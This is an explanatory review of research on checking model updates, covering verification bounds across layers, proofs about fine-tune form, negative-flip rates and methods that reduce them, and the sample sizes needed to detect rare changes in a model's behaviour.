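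A verifier could still save some work at the adapted layer, since the 16 numbers in Ah describe the whole change. The saving mostly ends there because later layers apply their own full matrices and non-linear functions to the difference, which generally spreads it beyond 16 directions. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also shift a model's behaviour broadly, for instance by weakening its safety training.

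### Worst-case and measured amplification

Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, gives both worst-case and measured amplification for a real language model, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights in 22 blocks. BlockCert copies each block into a simple explicit format, so that others can inspect or edit it, and then limits how far the reassembled model can drift from the original. Andric's theorem generalises the sum in the previous calculation:

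total difference ≤ the sum over all blocks i of εᵢ × Lᵢ₊₁ × Lᵢ₊₂ × … × (the factor of the last block)

Here εᵢ is the largest possible difference between the outputs of block i and its copy on the same input, and the L's are the amplification factors of the later blocks. Andric proved the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

BlockCert does not prove that the theorem's assumptions hold for TinyLlama. Each εᵢ should hold for every possible input, but BlockCert measures it on at most ten prompts with 251 tokens in total. A verifier proved amplification factors for the MLPs of five blocks, but only within a distance of 1 from a given point, and Andric combined these with weight-based estimates for attention. Andric therefore describes the certificates as evidence about the recorded inputs, not as guarantees for all inputs. The copies also have the same weights as the originals, so the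 measured errors are numerical discrepancies, not effects of fine-tuning.

The worst-case factors for the five blocks range from about 160,000 to 600,000. An edit to the model suggests that these are very pessimistic. Andric scaled the output of the MLP in block 15 by 0.33. On the test prompts, this moved the block's output by up to 4.26 and the model's final internal state by up to 42.23, about ten times as much. Six blocks follow block 15, so the average amplification was about 1.47 per block. If each had a worst-case factor of 200,000, the theorem would allow a total amplification of more than 10³¹.

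A factor near 1.5 may therefore be realistic for some edits, but no one can yet prove it for arbitrary inputs. The internal distances do not measure how the edit changed the model's replies. Judged by a simple keyword test, TinyLlama refused none of 12 harmful requests before the edit and three after it, and still answered all 12 harmless ones.

### Proofs for single layers of GPT-2

Ladner and Althoff obtained bounds that hold for every point in a region, but only by analyzing one layer at a time. They did not compare two versions of a model. Interpretability researchers often train a stand-in for part of a language model. The stand-in has many features, only a few of which are active at once, and people find these features easier to label than neurons. A transcoder imitates the output of an MLP, and a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the residual stream. An explanation based on a stand-in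 is trustworthy only if the stand-in stays close to the real layer.

To check this, Ladner and Althoff build a difference network, which feeds the same input to the layer and its stand-in and subtracts their outputs. The verifier encloses each output in a matrix times the input plus an interval for the approximation errors. Subtracting one enclosure from the other cancels what the matrices have in common, but the error intervals add up. VeryDiff has the same weakness without its differential zonotope, so a rule that tracks the difference directly might produce tighter bounds here too.

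The method handles wide layers well. GPT-2's stand-ins have 24,576 features, but the verifier combines them into a 768-by-768 matrix without building the wide zonotope. Verification took a median of 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop. Ladner and Althoff also verified single layers of Llama 3.2 1B, whose stand-in has 131,072 features.

For the autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the verified difference was typically below 1 in every coordinate. Replacing words with synonyms changes the model's own activations by about as much. In later layers, both the bounds and the differences found by an attack grew, so loose approximation was not the only cause of the larger bounds.

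The bounds also grow very fast with the size of the region. The table shows the median bound at layer 6 when every input number may vary by the same amount. One column is for the original autoencoder, and the other is for versions that Ladner and Althoff trained to keep the verified difference small.

| Each input number varies by up to | Original autoencoder | Trained for verification |
|---|---|---|
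| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

For the original autoencoder, a region 50 times as wide gave a bound more than 4,600 times as large. In the synonym regions, the largest variation in any coordinate was typically 0.69, and most coordinates presumably varied less. The special training reduced the bound on these regions by about 90 per cent.

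Ladner and Althoff also repeated the training with LoRA adapters, which restricted the change in the autoencoder's weights to low rank. Both the median bound and the reconstruction error on ordinary inputs were higher than when they trained all the weights. The median bound was 170 at rank 8 and 61 at rank 32, compared with 50 for full training. The reconstruction error was 132 at rank 8 and 766 at rank 32, compared with 16 for full training.

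Ladner and Althoff propose to cover the whole of GPT-2 by chaining the blocks. Each block's verified outputs would have to fit inside the region that the verifier assumed for the next block. They do not fit yet, and at layer 6 the assumed region is about five times too small. The same kind of difference network could in principle compare an MLP before and after a fine-tune, but the published tests do not include this.

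### Serving the old prediction when the check fails

A developer who checks each input when it arrives does not need a region. *Reference-Tail Trust* (Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez, 2026) does this for graph neural networks. These networks classify linked items, such as papers that cite one another, by repeatedly combining each item's numbers with those of its neighbours.

The reference model's weights stay fixed. An update consists of proposed changes to the model's activations, and the system calculates how much damage each change could do once it has passed through the remaining layers. A separate checker recalculates the total. If the total is within a set limit, users receive the new predictions. Otherwise they receive the reference model's predictions for the whole batch.

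The guarantee is that no class loses too much probability:

new probability ≥ e⁻ᴴ × old probability

In the main test H was 1, so every class keeps at least 37 per cent of its old probability. If the reference model gave a class 90 per cent, the updated model must give it at least 33 per cent. Another class could have up to 67 per cent, so this limit alone does not guarantee that the most probable class stays the same. A second, tighter limit applies to the average over a batch, with a corresponding H of 0.05.

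Amplification was an obstacle here too. The main network has 32 steps, each with a general amplification bound of 1.386, and multiplying these bounds gives about 34,000. Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez therefore calculate smaller factors that hold only near the activations' path for the current input. They also allow changes only in the last 16 steps, so fewer steps can amplify them.

On a network of scientific papers, the system reduced the average prediction loss by 0.0065. With 95 per cent confidence, fewer than 0.51 per cent of predictions changed from right to wrong. Both figures are statistical estimates from labelled data, because the proof limits damage but does not guarantee better accuracy. The system took 1.42 times as long as the reference model. A simpler method with the same guarantee, which adjusted only the final probabilities, reduced the loss by 0.0056 and took 1.25 times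 as long, so most of the benefit did not depend on changing the model's internals.

The experiments cover graphs, molecules, images and tables, but not language models. The guarantee applies only to predictions that pass through the checker, so a developer who fine-tunes a model and deploys it without the checker gets no guarantee.

### Proofs about the update's form

Proofs about a model's weights scale much better than proofs about its behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) gives proofs that the difference between the weights before and after an update respects a declared limit on its overall size, its rank or the number of weights changed. Anyone with both sets of weights could check this by subtracting them. The proofs are for an auditor who is not allowed to see the weights, and they reveal only that the update respects the limit.

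To prove a limit on rank, the fine-tuner encodes each weight matrix as a polynomial in two variables. If the weight difference has rank 8 or less, its polynomial is a sum of eight products, each multiplying a polynomial in one variable by a polynomial in the other. The auditor tests this equation at a random point. If the rank is higher than 8, the difference passes the test with a probability below 2⁻²⁴³ for matrices of up to 4,096 × 4,096.

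Shang and colleagues tried the method on GPT-2 with a rank-8 adapter. Producing the proofs took about six minutes on one processor core, and checking them took 10.5 milliseconds. The proofs occupied 1.7 megabytes, compared with 216 megabytes for the weight difference. The prototype simulates part of the cryptography, so these figures indicate how much time and storage the method would likely need, but they don't show that the system is ready to use.

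None of this limits what the updated model does, as Shang and colleagues say. Their policy for GPT-2 allowed each feed-forward matrix to change by a norm of up to 3.0. By the same reasoning as for adapters, such a change can move the layer's output by up to 30 if the input has length 10, and later layers can amplify that shift.

### Two implementations of the same model

*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares two programs that are supposed to run the same model with the same weights. Developers often test a language model in one software library and serve it with a faster one that may organise the computation quite differently. The paper's tool, EMERGE, runs both programs, looks for intermediate results with matching values, and searches for a general rule that explains each match. One such rule equates an operation in one library with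 a differently named operation in the other with the weight matrix transposed.

These rules are identities that hold whatever numbers the matrices contain, so EMERGE needs no ranges or amplification factors and can reuse a rule from one layer in all the others. It proved equivalence in 11 seconds for the smallest model tested and in 350 seconds for a Mistral model with 12 billion weights. It also detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found eight new ones. In one of the new bugs, both libraries ignored a GPT-2 setting that controls how attention scores are scaled if certain faster attention routines were in use.

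EMERGE's result is only partly a proof. It derived a rule 86 times for the five main models, proving it 64 times and relying on random tests for the other 22, mainly for specialised routines whose inner workings it cannot analyse. It also examines only the parts of a program that the chosen inputs activate, and Zhan and colleagues have not yet tried it on models with 200 billion weights.

EMERGE can check a change of serving software, but it is not suited to checking a fine-tune. Its rules cover how two programs compute the same function from the same weights, and they give no limit on the difference when the weights differ. By default it also counts values as a possible match if they agree to within about 0.01, so it could miss the small weight changes that fine-tuning often makes.

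## Why do better models lose correct answers, and can training prevent it?

An updated model can be more accurate than the reference model and still lose correct answers, because retraining changes many individual answers and the change in accuracy reflects only gains minus losses. Developers can reduce the losses by training the updated model to stay close to the reference model, or by averaging several models. In published tests, the best of these methods prevented up to about four fifths of the losses, while others prevented almost none. These results come from finite test sets, so they do not guarantee the same behavior on other inputs. Unlike the proofs described so far, however, these methods work on complete language models.

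### Counting flips

A negative flip is an input that the reference model gets right and the updated model gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Suppose an update raises accuracy on a test from 90 to 92 per cent:

| | Updated model right | Updated model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model right | 85% | 5% (negative flips) | 90% |
| Reference model wrong | 7% (positive flips) | 3% | 10% |
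| Total | 92% | 8% | 100% |

The 2-point gain is the 7 per cent of positive flips minus the 5 per cent of negative flips. An update with 2 per cent positive flips and no negative flips would have produced the same gain, so a developer who sees only the two accuracies cannot tell these updates apart. However, as *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility* (2021) points out, every negative flip is an error of the updated model, so the negative flip rate cannot exceed that model's error rate, which is 8 per cent here.

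Researchers use two definitions of the negative flip rate. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, divided the number of negative flips by the number of all items, which gives 5 per cent in the example. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number of items that the reference model got right, which gives 5/90, or 5.6 per cent. (*Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) describes the complement of this figure, the 94.4 per cent of correct answers that survive, under the name backward trust compatibility.)

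The choice matters most when the reference model is weak. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) replaced the small language model Phi 1 with Phi 1.5 and tested both on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 3.4 to 30 per cent. Only 2 per cent of all problems went from right to wrong, but these made up 59 per cent of the problems Phi 1 had answered correctly.

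Yan and colleagues also defined a relative rate, which divides the number of flips by the number expected if the two models made their errors independently. In the example, the expected number is 0.90 × 0.08 = 7.2 per cent of items, so the relative rate is 5/7.2, or 69 per cent. The relative rate helps distinguish an update that is more consistent with the reference model from one that only makes fewer errors overall.

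### Where flips come from

Many correct answers are lost through chance alone. Training normally starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so different runs reach about the same error rate but make errors on different inputs. Yan and colleagues compared two ResNet-152 image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. Both were 78.3 per cent accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes, but they differed on 10.4 per cent of the validation images. If half of those differences are losses, replacing one network with the other loses correct answers on 5.2 per cent of the images without improving overall accuracy.

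New training data adds further flips. When Yan and colleagues doubled the number of training images per class, the error rate fell from 28.6 to 23.7 per cent, but 4 per cent of the test images flipped from right to wrong. Increasing the number of classes from 500 to 1,000 caused negative flips on 8 per cent of the images from the original classes. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to shrinking margins. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the next highest logit. Adding classes leaves less room for each one, so a slight shift of a decision boundary is enough to change an answer.

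Flips can occur even on inputs that the reference model classified by a wide margin. In *ELODI*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2022) trained several classifiers, identical except for the random seed, to tell Labradors from French bulldogs. Some of the flipped photographs lay close to the decision boundary, but others lay far from it and flipped because retraining had moved their logits a long way. Yan and colleagues likewise found that flipped images tended to have high estimated uncertainty, but that the estimate did not separate them cleanly from the rest.

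### From image classifiers to language models

In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in text classifiers. They fine-tuned the language model BERT on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, then replaced it with other models fine-tuned on the same data. Changing only the random seed turned 2.3 to 4.2 per cent of items from right to wrong on four of the tasks, although accuracy moved by less than one point. Changing the architecture usually turned more items wrong. Switching to ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT, did so for 3.8 to 10.7 per cent.

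Echterhoff and colleagues studied updates to generative language models. Developers often train a LoRA adapter on such a model for their own task, and must retrain it when a new base model comes out. The experiment followed this routine with Llama, Vicuna and Phi models, using the same training procedure before and after each update. The table compares some of these results with those of earlier and later studies, with both flip rates calculated from the published figures.

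| Update | Test | Accuracy | Negative flips, of all items | Negative flips, of the reference model's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 69.8% → 74.2% | 4.9% | 7.0% |
| BERT-base to BERT-large | Matching questions (QQP) | 90.8% → 91.1% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 72.7% → 72.9% | 10.3% | 14.1% |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | Mathematics (GSM8K) | 24.5% → 33.1% | 8.5% | 34.7% |
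| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 31.7% → 31.1% | 9.2% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 41.5% → 43.6% | 12.2% | 29.3% |

Echterhoff and colleagues observed fewer negative flips in updates with a large gain in accuracy. This is partly because the flip rate is the number of flips divided by all items, and a weak old model has few correct answers to lose. On GSM8K, the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 had the lowest flip rate by that definition but lost the largest share of the old model's correct answers.

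### Can a developer predict which answers will go wrong?

If a measurement taken while the models run could identify likely flips, a developer could send those questions to the reference model or to a human. Sheng and Lu tested this idea in August 2026 on five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, using six tests of exam questions, mathematics and programming. The updates lost between 2.6 and 55.2 per cent of the reference model's correct answers. The highest figure came from a minor Mistral update on hard mathematics problems, even though overall accuracy there rose by 1.8 points.

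Sheng and Lu judged each signal by how well it ranked flips above answers that stayed correct, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their baseline was the updated model's confidence in its answer. They tested whether adding another signal to this baseline improved the ranking, since a signal can rank flips well on its own but only duplicate information already in the confidence score.

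Confidence was the best predictor for exam questions, with scores of 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro. On harder mathematics and on code, adding likelihood drift helped. Likelihood drift is how much more probability the updated model assigns to its own reply than the reference model does. On the hard mathematics test, adding it raised the score by 0.055 to 0.079 for three of the five updates and made almost no difference for the other two. No signal was best in every case, and combining several rarely beat the best single one. The reference model's confidence was informative on exam questions, but on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, it was close to chance for most updates.

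These scores cover only questions that the reference model got right, which a developer cannot identify without an answer key. On all the MMLU-Pro questions, the score for confidence fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, because low confidence also marks questions that both models get wrong. The difference between the two models' answer probabilities scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on the restricted set, where any changed answer must be wrong, so the signal only has to detect a change. On all questions it scored 0.67 to 0.77, because corrections change the probabilities too.

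Sheng and Lu also simulated sending the riskiest 10 per cent of questions back to the reference model. In the best of three cases, a Gemma update on HumanEval, this repaired 5 of 17 flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other two, the fallback repaired no more answers than it lost by discarding the update's improvements. Sheng and Lu chose the signals for these trials already knowing the results. A developer using this method would also have to keep both models running. All the models had 7 to 9 billion weights and answered without an extended reasoning phase, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to current systems.

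### Focal distillation

Most remedies act during training. Knowledge distillation trains one network to reproduce another's outputs, and a developer can use it to pull the updated model towards the reference model. Plain distillation also pulls it towards the reference model's errors. Yan and colleagues' focal distillation pulls harder where the reference model is right:

loss = classification loss + the sum over training images of (α + β × r) × D

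Here r is 1 if the reference model classifies the image correctly and 0 otherwise. D measures how far apart the two models' outputs are, for instance as half the squared distance between their logits. Yan and colleagues usually set α = 1 and β = 5, which gives an image six times as much weight in the added term if the reference model classifies it correctly than if it doesn't.

For two ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, this reduced negative flips from 6.4 to 2.4 per cent of images and raised the updated model's error rate only from 30.3 to 30.5 per cent. For an update from ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50, flips fell from 4.9 to 2.9 per cent, but the updated model's error rate rose from 25.9 to 26.3 per cent, losing about a tenth of the update's accuracy gain. When the update added classes, flips fell only from 8.1 to 7.1 per cent.

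Setting α to 0, so that training ignores the reference model wherever it is wrong, left 5.3 per cent of images flipping, against 3.9 per cent for plain distillation. Yan and colleagues' explanation is that the updated model has to learn the reference model's behaviour from all the images before it can reproduce the correct part. Raising β to 20 also failed. It produced more flips than no treatment did, and the error rate rose by three points.

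Xie and colleagues developed a similar method for text, framing the task as minimising the classification loss while keeping the flip rate below a chosen limit. Training cannot enforce this limit directly because the number of flips does not change smoothly with the weights. So they replaced the count with the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and applied it only to training examples that the updated model was currently flipping. Averaged over seven tasks, the flip rate fell from 4.3 to 3.0 per cent when only the random seed changed, and from 4.6 to 2.9 per cent when BERT-large replaced BERT-base. Average accuracy rose by more than a point in both cases.

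### Averaging several models

An ensemble runs several models on the same input and averages their logits or takes a vote. Zhao and colleagues explain why this reduces flips. For a given input, the logits vary from one training run to the next. If V₁ and V₂ are the variances for the old and new architectures, the difference between two ensembles of m models each has the variance

(V₁ + V₂) / m

With 16 models in each ensemble, the random part of the difference typically shrinks to a quarter of what it is between single models. If both ensembles have the same architecture, the average difference is zero, so flips almost disappear as the ensembles grow. If the architectures differ, a systematic difference remains, and flips level off above zero.

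Yan and colleagues compared an old and an updated ensemble, each made of 16 ResNet-18 networks, and measured negative flips on 1.7 per cent of images, against 6.4 per cent for single networks. The updated ensemble was also more accurate, but it had 187 million weights instead of 12 million, and each prediction took about 16 times as much computation. The result does not help a developer who has already deployed a single network, because the old model was an ensemble too.

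Xie and colleagues kept the reference model and replaced the updated model with an ensemble of five models that voted. When only the random seed changed, flips fell from 4.3 to 1.9 per cent, which was better than distillation. For the update from BERT-base to BERT-large, flips fell only from 4.6 to 3.6 per cent, and distillation did better. *Improving Prediction Backward-Compatiblility in NLP Model Upgrade with Gated Fusion* (2023) explains the difference. An ensemble of new models removes flips caused by chance in training, but it cannot remove systematic ones because it has no connection to the reference model. Adding more models to the ensemble soon stopped helping.

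Two methods avoid running an ensemble after deployment. Xie and colleagues trained 20 models and kept the one with the fewest flips relative to the other 19. On one small task, this reduced flips from 4.3 to 2.8 per cent when the seed changed, slightly better than the five-model vote. ELODI distils the ensemble into a single model. The developer trains several copies of the new architecture with different seeds, averages their logits, trains another model to match those averages for the highest-scoring classes, and deploys only that model. For an update from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, Zhao and colleagues report 29 per cent fewer flips than earlier methods. Training still takes several times as much computation as usual.

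Ricci and colleagues compared such methods on updates that add classes. Their method adds a constant k to the logits of the new classes during training and removes it afterwards. During training, the model can therefore predict an old class only if its logit exceeds those of the new classes by more than k, and this margin remains once the constant is removed. To preserve accuracy on the new classes, the training also distils from both the reference model and an ordinary new model, which the developer must train first. The table gives results with ResNet-18, using the KL-divergence version of both focal distillation and margin-preserving training.

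| Method | CIFAR-100: negative flips | CIFAR-100: error, all classes | ImageNet: negative flips | ImageNet: error, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 14.0% | 39.1% | 9.2% | 32.9% |
| Focal distillation | 11.9% | 38.8% | 8.1% | 32.7% |
| ELODI | 10.6% | 38.5% | 7.6% | 32.1% |
| Margin-preserving training | 9.3% | 38.6% | 6.1% | 32.8% |

Even the best method left about two thirds of the flips in place.

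### Moving part of the way in weight space

Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, leave the training loss alone. They fine-tune the reference model on the old and new data together and then mix the two sets of weights:

final weights = α × reference weights + (1 − α) × updated weights

This is the same as adding a fraction, 1 − α, of the weight difference to the reference model, so with α = 0.3 the developer keeps 70 per cent of the update. Since the mixing happens after training, the developer can try many values of α on a validation set and pick one that gives few flips without a noticeable loss of accuracy.

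Schumann and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, using requests to a virtual assistant, banking queries and news articles. When the update added more examples of existing classes, ordinary retraining flipped 3.0 to 3.4 per cent of test items. Interpolation reduced this to between 0.8 and 1.5 per cent. Accuracy was unchanged for two of the datasets and fell from 86.2 to 85.5 per cent for the banking queries. Part of the benefit came from starting at the reference weights, which alone cut flips on the banking queries from 3.0 to 1.6 per cent. Averaging the weights of 16 updated models before mixing reduced flips further, to between 0.6 and 0.9 per cent, but took 16 times as much training. When the update added a class of news articles, interpolation made little difference (3.6 per cent against 3.5).

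The method needs no extra computation when the model runs, but the two models must have closely related weights. Schumann and colleagues also tried interpolating towards a model fine-tuned afresh from the original pretrained RoBERTa. This model's weights were three times as far from the reference model's, and interpolations between the two performed badly over most of the distance. For the same reason, the method does not suit a model retrained from scratch, and it cannot work across different architectures.

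### MUSCLE's compatibility adapter

A new base model is exactly the case that interpolation cannot handle, and MUSCLE was built for it. The developer first trains an ordinary task adapter for the new base model. A copy of this adapter then goes through further training on the same task data, with a rule that chooses a teacher for every token:

- If the copy currently predicts the correct next token, it learns to match the updated model's probabilities.
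- If it predicts a wrong token, it learns to match the reference model's probabilities.

The loss is the KL divergence from the chosen teacher, averaged over all tokens. Only the finished adapter runs in deployment, so users get answers just as quickly, but the developer has to run another round of training with two teachers.

When Llama 1 was updated to Llama 2, MUSCLE reduced negative flips on HellaSwag from 10.3 to 6.1 per cent of items, a drop of 41 per cent. On the mathematics problems the drop was 11 per cent. MUSCLE also raised accuracy on HellaSwag from 72.9 to 79.5 per cent, and a more accurate model has fewer flips of any kind. Yan and colleagues' relative rate, which takes account of this, fell by about a fifth, from 52 to 41 per cent, so roughly half of the improvement reflects higher accuracy rather than greater consistency with Llama 1. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that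 the adapter combines knowledge from both models, as an ensemble does.

MUSCLE did little to reduce flips where the reference model was much worse than the updated one. For Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 on the mathematics problems, it removed 2 per cent of the flips and lowered accuracy by three points. This is unsurprising, since one of the teachers is right only 3.4 per cent of the time. For Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 on HellaSwag, flips increased slightly.

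### FlipGuard and preference training

Preference training adjusts a language model towards replies that people prefer, but it can also make good replies worse, for example by making the model refuse harmless questions. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty that applies only when a reply seems to have become worse than the reference model's. The reference model is the model as it was just before preference training.

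How FlipGuard detects a loss depends on the training method. In PPO, the model writes replies and a separate reward model scores them, so the penalty applies if the reference model's reply scores higher by more than a small margin. In DPO, the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies without a reward model, and the penalty applies if the updated model finds the better reply less probable than the reference model did. The full loss is

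preference loss − γ × t × log(probability of the better reply)

where t is 1 if the penalty applies and 0 otherwise, and γ is small, usually 0.01. The added term raises the probability of the reply worth keeping.

Zhu and colleagues counted a negative flip whenever a judge preferred the reference model's reply. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, FlipGuard reduced flips after DPO from 48 to 23 per cent on a summarisation dataset and from 40 to 32 per cent on general instructions. After PPO on the same instructions, flips fell only from 26.5 to 24.1 per cent. The share of replies judged better than the reference model's usually rose too, but it fell from 50 to 44 per cent after DPO on one dataset of helpful and harmless replies. Applying the penalty to every example worked almost as well as FlipGuard on the general instructions, with flips at 32.2 per cent against 31.9. It did clearly worse on a Chinese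 dataset about values, where it reduced flips from 54 to 42 per cent and FlipGuard reduced them to 28.

FlipGuard also partly preserved a skill that the preference data did not target. DPO on general instructions cut the model's GSM8K score from 40 to 5 per cent, but with FlipGuard the score fell only to 25 per cent.

It is easier to limit how many correct answers a model loses when the update is narrower. In *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), the update only trains a visual question-answering model to abstain when a question has no answer. Its answers otherwise stay the same, so the model can lose a correct answer only by abstaining, and a threshold set on held-out images limits how often that happens.

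### Inherited mistakes, missing labels and untested inputs

A developer can bring the negative flip rate to zero by keeping the reference model. Methods that pull an update towards the reference model bring it closer to this useless solution, and they carry over some of the reference model's errors. Focal distillation still gives a weight of 1 to images that the reference model gets wrong. MUSCLE turns to the reference model whenever the new adapter is wrong, whether or not the reference model is right. Echterhoff and colleagues defend this by arguing that users learn to work around a model's familiar mistakes, so a new wrong answer can be more annoying than the old one. They also warn that the updated model might inherit old biases this way, but they did not test this.

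Developers also need labels to tell whether a changed answer is a loss or a correction. Without labels, they can only count the changes. Focal distillation and MUSCLE require labels for the training data, and calculating any flip rate requires them for the test data.

Open-ended replies have no single correct answer, so researchers use crude measures of whether a reply got worse. For dialogue summaries, Echterhoff and colleagues counted a negative flip whenever the updated model's summary scored lower on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. Llama 2 scored lower than Llama 1 on 49 per cent of the dialogues, although its average score was slightly higher. Two equally good models that word their summaries differently would each score lower about half the time, so the 49 per cent may contain few real losses. The flip rate also depends on the judge.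 For the same DPO-trained model on the same general instructions, it was 56 per cent with a reward model as judge, 40 per cent with GPT-4 Turbo and 24 per cent with Llama 3 70B. These differences are larger than most of FlipGuard's improvements.

The rate also depends on which inputs are in the test. A larger sample of the same kind of input makes the estimate more reliable, but it does not reveal losses on other kinds. Xie and colleagues looked for such losses with CheckList, which tests one linguistic skill at a time on hundreds of sentence pairs generated from a template. They tested whether BERT-large still recognised paraphrases that BERT-base had handled correctly. When a word had been swapped for a synonym, BERT-large failed in 77 per cent of cases, averaged over five seeds. The flip rate on an ordinary test set had been only a few per cent.

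Distillation reduced the synonym failures to 20 per cent and the average over ten such tests from 38 to 20 per cent. But failures rose from 12 to 41 per cent on the test of whether the model distinguishes "he" from "she". Individual models tended to pass or fail nearly all the cases built from one template, so these averages vary widely with the random seed. A deployed model may therefore have lost an entire skill even though its overall flip rate fell.

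## How many samples does it take to detect a rare change in behaviour?

If an update doubles the rate of a behaviour from 1 in 10,000 replies to 2 in 10,000, testers need about 235,000 replies from each version to detect the change reliably. If a behaviour occurs in 1 in 100,000 replies, they need about 300,000 to see it once. Most test sets for language models have hundreds or thousands of prompts, which is enough to measure common changes, such as most negative flips, but not rare ones. Several methods need fewer samples, but they depend on assumptions that testers often cannot check.

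### False alarms, missed changes and power

A comparison based on samples can give a false alarm, showing a change when the two versions behave alike, or it can miss a real change. Both errors can happen by chance, since even two runs of the same model rarely give identical counts.

Testers usually fix the false-alarm rate in advance, most often at 5 per cent. They then choose a sample large enough to give the test the power they want, where power is the probability of detecting a real change of a given size. A test with 80 per cent power misses one such change in five. With a fixed number of samples, a stricter limit on false alarms means more missed changes.

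### Seeing a rare behaviour once

Suppose each reply shows a behaviour with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n replies all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, testers need (1 − p)ⁿ to be at most 0.05, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For p = 1/100,000, the exact answer is 299,572. *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula for the smallest sample that can show that a rate is below a chosen threshold. By the same formula, if 1,000 replies contain no instance of the behaviour, testers can rule out only rates above about 0.3 per cent.

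*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) contrasts evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions a day. A test with 1,000 prompts has a 99 per cent chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 replies. At a billion replies a day, the same behaviour would occur about 10,000 times.

Cost is also an obstacle when testing agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. According to *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a complex agent run on a leading model costs 5 to 15 dollars, so 300,000 runs would cost at least 1.5 million dollars.

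### Detecting a doubling

Seeing a behaviour does not show that the update made it more common. For that, testers must compare two rates, p₁ for the reference model and p₂ for the updated model. If they take n replies from each, the difference between the observed rates varies by chance, with a standard error of

√((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n)

A two-sided test, which looks for changes in either direction, keeps false alarms to 5 per cent if it reports a change only when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Observed differences scatter around the true one. For 80 per cent of them to exceed the limit, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.80 in total. Solving for n gives

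n = 2.80² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.0002, the required sample size is 7.85 × 0.0003 / 0.00000001, or about 235,000 replies per version. Testers would expect about 24 instances of the behaviour from the reference model and 47 from the updated one. Bhardwaj uses a one-sided version of the formula, which tests only for deterioration and replaces 1.96 with 1.645. This lowers the requirement to about 185,000 replies per version.

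| Rate in the reference model | Replies needed to see it once | Replies per version needed to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 24,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.35 million |

Larger changes are much easier to detect. A tenfold rise from 1 to 10 in 10,000 takes only about 11,000 replies per version.

### Giving both versions the same prompts

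The calculation so far treats the two sets of replies as unrelated. If both versions answer the same prompts, testers can compare the replies prompt by prompt, which often takes far fewer samples.

Suppose two versions answer the same 1,000 questions. The reference model gets 500 right and the updated model 480. Both are right on 440 questions and both wrong on 460. On the other 100 they disagree, with 60 answers going from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right. If the update had not changed the underlying accuracy, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of 60 or more going from right to wrong would then be 2.8 per cent, so this is fairly good evidence of a decline. A tester who treated the two scores as independent samples would calculate a 19 per cent chance of a drop at least this large and probably dismiss it as noise.

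This is a one-sided form of a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It does not use the 900 questions on which the versions agree. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) adapted the test to language models that developers have modified to run faster or more cheaply. For typical values of 50 per cent accuracy and 10 per cent disagreement, they calculate that ignoring the pairing overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2. In one of their tests, a quantised version of Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.79 points of accuracy over several datasets. Under the paired test, the probability of a loss this lopsided arising by chance was about 1 in 59,000.

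A question whose result stays the same after the update gives no information about the change, so Kübler and colleagues recommend removing questions whose result is unlikely to flip. They report cutting the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro by almost half while keeping most of the questions that flipped.

A disagreement alone is not evidence of harm. The same model can give different answers on different hardware, or when a server groups requests differently, because rounding errors accumulate in a different order. Kübler and colleagues cite accuracy differences of up to 9 per cent from these causes in reasoning models. The test therefore checks whether losses outnumber gains, not how many disagreements there are in total.

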